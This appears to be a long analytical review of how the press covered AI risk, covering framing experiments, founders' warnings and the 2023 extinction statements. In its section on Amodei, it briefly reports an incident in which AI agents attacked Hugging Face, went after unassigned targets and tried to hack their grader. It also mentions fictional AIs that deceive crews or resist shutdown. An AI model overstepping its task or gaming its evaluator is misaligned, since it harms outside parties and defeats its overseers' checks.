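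Together, these studies make it unlikely that science fiction dominated serious newspapers' coverage of AI up to 2024. They are much weaker evidence about television, tabloids or social media. Even the 27-country collection includes only about a quarter of the articles the researchers wanted, partly because of paywalls. Readers may also remember an image that rarely appears, and counting articles cannot detect that.

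### Experiments on "killer robots"

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons accuse the campaigners who say "killer robots" of using science fiction films to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that accusation in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise on the politics site Good Authority.

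Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and compared attitudes to autonomous weapons when the questions used the term "killer robots" and when they did not. They also asked which of a list of popular science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards. If thinking about *Terminator* makes people more hostile to such weapons, the half asked about the films first should have been more hostile.

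Neither the label nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a large effect of the reminder. Young and Carpenter concluded that the campaigners' language was unlikely to be why so many Americans opposed the weapons.

The researchers did find an effect among the keenest science-fiction viewers. People who had seen many of the films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The link with viewing habits doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, since keen viewers may differ from other people in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but it concerns a small group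 within the sample, where chance differences are larger.

Carpenter similarly reported that support for a ban campaign did not change when a survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She thought the name did affect media coverage, so a science-fiction phrase might help a cause get into the newspapers without changing readers' minds.

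Public opinion on autonomous weapons can change. In a reply on the politics blog Duck of Minerva (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. He and Carpenter disagreed about survey methods but agreed on much of what the results meant. People seem to respond more to a reason for having the weapons than to a frightening name for them, though this comparison relies on separate surveys.

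### Experiments on pictures and articles

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures and text together in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. The survey randomly assigned each person to one of four text groups and one of four picture groups. One text group read that AI could "improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", another read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither. One picture group saw the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, another saw two friendly real robots, a third saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, and a fourth saw no pictures.

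Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support). People who read the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening text averaged 2.41. That difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who read neither text, who averaged 2.50.

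Pictures alone had no significant effect, and their influence depended on the text beside them. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening text with Skynet and Ultron. This gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 combinations, which differ in both text and pictures, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing a Terminator picture from an article. The interaction between text and pictures accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's scores.

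This experiment also can't show how film pictures affect support for AI safety research. The question about public money concerned AI research in general, and the published averages combine its answers with those about AI development and a ban. Someone frightened by Skynet might want less money for AI and more for making it safe. The study didn't test repeated exposure either, since each person saw one short statement and one set of pictures once.

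Obozintsev tested whole articles instead of single sentences. In March 2018, 176 students read one of four versions of a *New York Times* piece about software that recognises emotions. The hopeful version described better medical care. The Pandora's box version warned that insurers might charge depressed customers more and that employers might reprimand bored staff. A third version included both, and a fourth had only a neutral introduction.

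The students who read about both benefits and dangers reported more positive emotions, but the articles had no detectable effect on fear, worry or any opinion about AI. Even the effect on positive emotions may be due to chance, because Obozintsev ran three statistical tests on each of 12 outcomes, and 36 tests would produce one or two "significant" results on average even if the articles had no effect. The Pandora's box version also covered privacy and work, so the experiment is better evidence about warnings of present harms than about warnings of killer robots.

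Before most of the opinion questions, Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI. Many wrote about machines taking over or being out of human control, whichever version they had just read, so an article about insurance had not replaced the images they already had. Their answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

These brief treatments do not show how a complete story affects opinion. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. These results do not apply directly to AI, because many dystopias are about rebels fighting oppressive governments, and readers may learn about rebellion from them without learning about machines.

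### Whether fiction misleads or informs

The worry that fiction distorts public views of AI is older than ChatGPT. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on stories about AI in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and Media Representation*, a textbook chapter that cites the report, argues that films such as *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system, lead many people to believe that machines have feelings or soon will. The scholar Ed Finn, quoted by Good Authority from the *New York Times*, called stories of killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how such systems should work.

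This complaint is right only if fiction changes what people believe, and for the worse. The experiments on labels and pictures only weakly support the first claim. They cannot establish the second, because they mainly measured whether people liked or opposed a technology, and opposing autonomous weapons, for example, is not a factual error. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections. Respondents may not have known where their fears came from, but a person could hold those objections without having seen a film.

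Obozintsev asked students what AI brought to mind, and some wrote "Skynet." Young and Carpenter's respondents were giving reasons for a political view, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A person may picture a Terminator on hearing "autonomous weapon" and still oppose such weapons because no soldier would be responsible for a mistake.

Asking about specific beliefs would be a better test of whether people misjudge AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of short definitions of AI, with questions before and after. The two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI finds patterns in data, and reduced their focus on AI as sentient or conscious. About a fifth of participants said their understanding had changed. This suggests that at least some of the ideas about AI found in films are easy to correct, though the questions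 did not establish whether people got them from films. People who learn that AI isn't conscious may also wrongly conclude that it is safe, since a machine can cause harm without being conscious, as Stuart Russell argued in 2015.

Nobody can yet judge whether the public's answers to the most disputed questions are right. Experts disagree widely, for example, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If a film raised someone's estimate of that chance from 1% to 10%, a sceptic would say the film had misled them, while a worried researcher might say it had helped.

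Defenders of science fiction reply that it makes an abstract danger imaginable. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* argues that stories like *Terminator* help people cope with real technologies. Researchers cited by Good Authority describe films and novels as "synthetic experiences" that train people to think in slightly different ways. Nobody has lived through losing control of a very capable machine, so people may have only imagined cases to learn from, though these could just as easily teach them something false.

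The lesson people take from a film may depend on which part they remember. In the plot of *2001* and its sequel, as Obozintsev summarises them, HAL's basic programming requires it to process information openly and accurately, but it has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. This conflict leads to something like a breakdown, and HAL kills because of that rather than out of hatred. The plot is close to the account of real AI risk in which people give a machine badly chosen instructions. *Terminator* contains a similar idea. The military builds Skynet to avoid human error and slow reactions, and the system attacks after its creators try to switch it off. A viewer could learn from this that a machine may resist being shut down, or merely that robots are evil.

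The existing experiments count against the idea that a journalist greatly changes opinion by adding the words "killer robots" or a still from a film. But they cannot measure what decades of films have done, because almost everyone in the comparison groups grew up with the same stories. If *Terminator* made the whole public more afraid in the 1980s and 1990s, both groups in a modern experiment would start out equally afraid, and an extra picture might not make either group more so.

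An experiment could better test whether fiction misleads people or helps them imagine the danger. It would give people the same factual report about an AI failure with a picture from a film, a diagram or no picture, and then ask what caused the failure and what might prevent another. If fiction misleads, readers who saw the film picture should more often attribute the failure to malice or consciousness. If it helps, they should understand or remember the real cause at least as well as the other readers. Asking again some weeks later would show whether the picture had any lasting effect beyond being remembered.

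## Company founders as the source of the warnings

Reporters have often built stories about AI danger around a famous person instead of a film. Since 2014, many of the most widely reported warnings have come from people who founded or ran technology companies, and by 2026 most of these people were building advanced AI themselves. Founders can get warnings into newspapers that might ignore the same words from a professor. But readers also have reason to doubt these warnings, because the founders' companies may gain from readers' fear or from the rules the founders propose.

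### Musk's warnings in 2014

Elon Musk had been warning about AI for months before his gift to safety research. In June 2014 he referred to *The Terminator* on the business channel CNBC and said he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on developments. In August he recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He made his best-known remark at the MIT symposium on 24 October, when he said that developing AI was "summoning the demon". He added that in such stories the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but he can't.

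Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" implies that the builders of a powerful AI may be wrongly confident of controlling it, but it doesn't explain how control would fail. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quotes Musk as increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) also reported his call for international rules, but its headline mentioned only the demon.

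The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man, and repeated his line that the film computer HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. It said that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens". It also quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who thought AI was an irrelevant worry compared with government surveillance and unwinnable wars. Musk had made his name with cars and rockets, which showed that he could run difficult engineering projects but not that he could predict what AI would do.

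### OpenAI's launch in December 2015

On 11 December 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society and how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". They promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish their work. Backers had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

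OpenAI's launch announcement described a general AI laboratory with a public-spirited aim and set out no programme of safety research, although people remember the launch as a safety project. One sentence did mention safety. In the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), it states that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website in June 2026, the same sentence ended at "as possible", without the word "safely", which had made safety a limit on how widely OpenAI should share its technology.

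The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Tech leaders launch nonprofit to save the world from killer robots*, though the announcement didn't mention robots. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) was more sober but claimed that there had been "little practical effort" to address the danger of superintelligent AI, overlooking the safety grants that Musk's gift had funded earlier that year.

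In 2014 Musk warned mainly about AI that other people were building, although he had invested in some of it. After he and Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, they were warning about a technology that their own organisation was trying to build.

### Musk and Zuckerberg in July 2017

KPBS (2017) reported that on 15 July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that governments should intervene before the harm was done. He wasn't in favour of regulation generally. According to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017), he had first asked some of the governors to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

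Eight days later Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions in a live video. He called people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" pretty irresponsible. eTeknix's *Musk* also quotes him as saying that arguments for slowing AI were "really questionable", because anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited".

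Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg answered the other's argument. Zuckerberg's point about safer cars didn't address Musk's request for early regulation, which need not prevent anyone from making them, and Tesla was working on self-driving. Musk's reply questioned Zuckerberg's competence and gave no reason to fear AI. When a Twitter user asked him for strong arguments in a well-written piece, he answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon…"

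*Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017), a *Fortune* article about that exchange, opened with "Popcorn, please." IBTimes UK's headline, *Billionaire bun fight*, made the dispute sound like slapstick, and Silicon Republic's *AI bunfight erupts* (2017) suggested a special episode of *Celebrity Deathmatch*, a television series in which clay models of famous people fight. *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), from the news agency AFP, gave more of the substance, explaining why Musk wanted regulation early and describing his fear that people would become like house cats beside much cleverer machines. Even this article told readers more about the quarrel than about how a machine might escape control or what a regulator could do about it.

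### Amodei's call for slower development in 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He and others founded the company after leaving OpenAI. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the dangers of AI, after sharing it with the news site Axios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called him the architect of "the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" and reported his warning of civilisation-level damage in the same sentence. Quartz described the essay as resembling a threat assessment but also reading as "a positioning statement".

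In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He described the danger in much more detail than Musk had in 2014. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also pointed to a real incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, and he guessed that this could happen within 6 to 12 months.

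Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators employee-like access, and said that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries should then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, he argued, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two would now be very useful, though his proposals did not mean halting progress. A slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, in his view, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time.

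Other executives disagreed about who should keep AI safe, even when they agreed about the pace. The table is based mainly on *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an AP overview from 16 September.

| Executive | Coordinated slowdown? | Who or what should keep AI safe |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Outside evaluators, common standards and governments |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Outside evaluators and mandatory national requirements |
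| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes ("Dario is right") | Competitors, who would test one another's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction, not yet the details | A standards body, probably paid for by the industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Evaluators, with control spread well beyond a few companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Each company, which has an incentive to avoid liability |
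| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Market forces, without new laws |

Huang and Zuckerberg both acknowledged safety concerns while opposing a slowdown. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports Huang's advice to "run as fast as you can", along with his caveat that a company should stop and get things right if it feels its product is out of control. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. His objection to slowing AI had changed little since 2017, but he now based it on companies' incentives instead of the prospect of safer cars.

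This time the press had a mechanism to explain, and it sometimes explained it incorrectly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the Hugging Face incident as an agent misbehaving in "a joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same article set out Amodei's proposals clearly and warned that the short replies from Altman and Musk were not full endorsements.

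### What a famous messenger adds

*An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's study for the Reuters Institute, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Musk was mentioned in 12% of the articles, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*. That is a lot for one founder, but the figure includes any kind of mention, so it doesn't show how many readers saw his warnings.

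The study also found that a third of sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities, and that most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. (The Oxford Martin School describes the figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen, who worked on the study, describes it as a third of unique sources, which is more likely to be right.) Coverage that uses company sources is usually favourable, as Vicsek and colleagues found in American newspapers, so a founder who warns about his own technology is unusual as well as famous. He also seems to be speaking against his own interests, which people tend to find believable.

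Founders may also get credit for knowledge they lack. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best. The assumption is reasonable for some questions. Anthropic's staff can see tests of unreleased models, so they may notice failures before outsiders do. But they have no comparable evidence about the probability of human extinction or how much risk a society should accept in return for new medicines.

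Fame can also work against a warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that anyone can read Amodei's essay neutrally. He writes that people who see Amodei as the good AI executive will find the essay responsible, while those who see him as a huckster will find more hucksterism.

Americans seem to have a low opinion of AI executives. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter thezvi in autumn 2026 that the heads of AI companies were even less popular than politicians when it came to power. Yet in polling by David Shor that he quotes, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People can evidently accept the warning without much liking the executives who give it. These polls can't show whether the founders persuaded anyone, because disliking an executive's power is different from disbelieving what he says about his product.

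The experiments on headlines and film pictures don't show whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from a founder, because neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Bingaman and colleagues compared speakers. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning attributed to different people, such as Amodei, a university scientist and an employee who had resigned. The researcher should also tell some participants that the speaker's company was about to sell shares. If that information greatly reduced their concern, suspicion of the speaker's motives would matter more than the speaker's fame.

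### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Critics suspect that founders' warnings are advertising, since a founder who says his product could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Ball argues that technology executives encourage the idea that AI is so dangerous because it comes from their special genius. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's planned public share sale, while others thought he hadn't gone nearly far enough.

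Critics also suspect that founders give these warnings to win favourable rules. A company may ask the government to require tests that the company already runs and that its competitors would find expensive. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation serves the companies it was meant to restrain. Alberto quotes a version of this charge from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

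Karpf makes the strongest case, because it doesn't require Amodei to be lying. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. The company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, talking of a $30 trillion market, and preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Proving Amodei sincere would not answer this argument, because a sincere person can still find it easiest to believe in the remedies that suit his company.

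The evaluators are Karpf's main example. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators who earned the same would depend on money from people invested in Anthropic. He expects something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before fraud brought the energy company down.

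This is a serious objection to a voluntary scheme like the one Anthropic had committed to. It is weaker against Amodei's full plan, in which governments would require other leading companies to do the same. Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. His better point is that the industry shouldn't shape the rules that govern it.

### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the founders say that frightening the public is a reckless way to advertise, because it invites regulation. Mowshowitz reported that by early October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and California's attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena. A commentator who watched a Senate hearing on rogue AI thought that every senator there wanted much harsher liability for developers. No company would choose this as publicity. But a company that hopes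 to shape regulation wants some regulation, so this defense is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. The inquiries also had more to do with the hacking incidents than with anything a founder had said.

Mowshowitz replies that if companies wanted to spread fear as marketing, they would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where he had enjoyed designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Jacob Coxon's earlier resignation from Anthropic reached a far larger audience. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

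A person who gives up a good job probably means what he says, but this is little evidence about his former employer, since a chief executive might want to issue the warnings himself while keeping his staff quiet. Still, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Mint, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, two months before Amodei's essay. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Employees may own shares in their companies, so their signatures may be partly self-interested, but they show that the idea had wide support below the chief executives.

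Many people who warn about AI have no AI company to promote. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI existed, and Stephen Hawking also gave warnings. Musk made his remarks at MIT more than a year before he helped found OpenAI, so they are hard to explain as an advertisement for it. The industry didn't invent the fear. Ball could accept this, since he accuses companies of exploiting an old story about intelligent machines and setting the terms of the current discussion.

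The executives who oppose a slowdown also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and Meta is trying to catch up with its rivals. A reader who distrusts Amodei's call for slower progress because Anthropic is in the lead has a similar reason to distrust the claim by Nvidia's Huang that the market needs no new laws.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

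A founder's motives don't determine whether his warning is true. Outside investigators can examine what the agents did to Hugging Face without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. His motives matter more when a government decides whether to adopt the remedy he proposes, because a real danger can still lead to rules that mainly protect the company that pointed it out.

The most informative evidence would be his response to rules that burden Anthropic more than its rivals. For example, a government could appoint and pay the evaluators, let them publish their findings, and give Anthropic no power to remove them. If Anthropic supported both this and strict liability for harm done by its models, the charge of capture would look much weaker. If it campaigned against both while still asking for the tests it already runs, Karpf's account would look right.

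Anthropic's behaviour after an unfavourable report would be nearly as useful. An evaluator might conclude, a month before the release of an important new model, that the model was unsafe, when no competitor was willing to wait. A company that put safety first would accept the delay and keep the evaluator, while one that mainly wanted a reputation for safety would find a reason to change the arrangement.

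Timing is much less useful. Amodei published his essay soon after a serious AI incident and shortly before a planned sale of shares, which is consistent with either sincere concern or a commercial motive. Lobbying records and internal emails would be better evidence, particularly if they showed executives privately resisting a rule they had praised in public, or worrying about dangers they had no commercial reason to mention.

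## The extinction warnings of 2023 and whether they distract from present harms

In the spring of 2023, several technology founders joined hundreds of scientists in two public appeals about AI, and the general press began covering the risk of human extinction. Other researchers objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, meaning damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. The largest experiments testing it found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction make readers less worried about present harms, but those experiments cannot show how the warnings affected newspapers, research budgets or laws.

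### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

The letter never uses the word "extinction". The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or end human control of civilisation. Most lists of present harms also include misinformation and job loss. The signatories wanted new regulators, outside audits, watermarks to identify synthetic material, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

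The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Some signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing a Vice report, named Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping among the supposed signatories. It also noted that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021.

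### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. It names no cause or remedy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. A short preamble says the statement is meant to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

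The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta signed.

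In the same press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and companies should address the existential risk while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use, so the organisers were not asking anyone to ignore present harms. But newspapers mainly quoted the one-sentence statement, which mentions only extinction.

### How the press covered the warnings

The *New York Times* ran its report in the technology section of its website, but the story soon spread well beyond technology reporters. The German broadcaster DW covered the statement the same day in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of existential-risk talk, notes that the question also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament that year.

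The statement was hard to place in either the science-fiction frame or the real-risk frame. Extinction is the plot of many films, but this warning came from prominent scientists, who compared the risk to dangers that governments already plan for. The Decoder quotes Charlotte Siegmann, co-founder of a think tank on AI risks, as acknowledging that talk of the end of humanity "can feel like science fiction". She then lists practical causes such as competition and carelessness.

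Reporters also gave sceptics plenty of coverage. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Gizmodo told readers in its own voice that the industry wanted them to focus on hypothetical problems instead of real ones.

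Stories like these complicate the idea that the extinction warnings distract from present harms, because the warnings gave reporters a reason to interview people who study those harms. Baker, for example, used his interview to talk about harms AI was already causing.

### What the critics claimed

The worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is older than the two texts. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues. Critics of the letter from Max Tegmark's institute made much the same point that he had made about the *Terminator* films in 2015.

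The most detailed version is AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks, but thought the letter had chosen a speculative version of each:

- The letter warned of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan were more concerned about people who trust careless output, and gave the example of the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool.
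- The letter warned that AI might take all the jobs. They expected it to shift power from workers to companies, and pointed to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.
- The letter warned of losing control of civilisation. They worried about chatbots that leaked confidential details, and about AI assistants that hackers could turn against their users.

They wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks". They also objected that a pause would do nothing about systems already on the market. That is a good objection to the pause, but it doesn't apply to the audits, watermarks and liability that the letter also requested.

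The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks. But they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

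Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, advised readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that companies use poor research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination as the real threats. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and lets executives and technologists dominate the debate.

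*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, raised a separate objection, arguing that signatories who really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should shut down their data centres. A reader can accept this objection without accepting that the warnings distract from present harms, or the reverse.

### The steps in the argument

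The distraction hypothesis is true only if people and institutions have limited attention, if they give more of it to extinction by giving less to present harms rather than to something else, and if money and laws follow attention.

The dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms is mostly about which other stories they displace. Almost everyone accepts that attention is limited, and a newspaper that prints an extra story about extinction has to leave something out. But the omitted story could be about tax or football, and the extinction story might even lead readers and editors to take more interest in AI generally, including its present harms.

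In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, helping technology executives dominate policy debates, and leading companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. They found no evidence that such talk increases investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear of existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on both existential risk and present harms.

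They also point out that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics and others without an executive's interests. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Still, the critics were the ones making a causal claim, and they offered little evidence for it.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

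Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individual readers worry less about AI's present harms when they worry more about extinction. Their first study, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose afterwards which predictions to test.

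Participants, including the control group that read no headlines, answered questions about existential risks, present harms and benefits. For each outcome, they judged how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

The existential headlines slightly raised readers' concern about catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted readers from present harms, readers should have rated those harms lower. The table shows the difference between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none.

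| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the seven differences are small, and six are in the opposite direction to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Only the first study's rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

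The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which would mean that people who read about extinction thought present harms mattered less. After correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit for significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third study rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales. The drop may have been a fluke, but the studies also differed in design. Participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

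In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The ten-year limit in the likelihood question probably explains some of the gap in likelihood, because someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 would have to give it a low rating.

A bigger limitation is that participants can rate both dangers highly, while a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. The researchers asked some participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but they based their published test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

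### How people read the result

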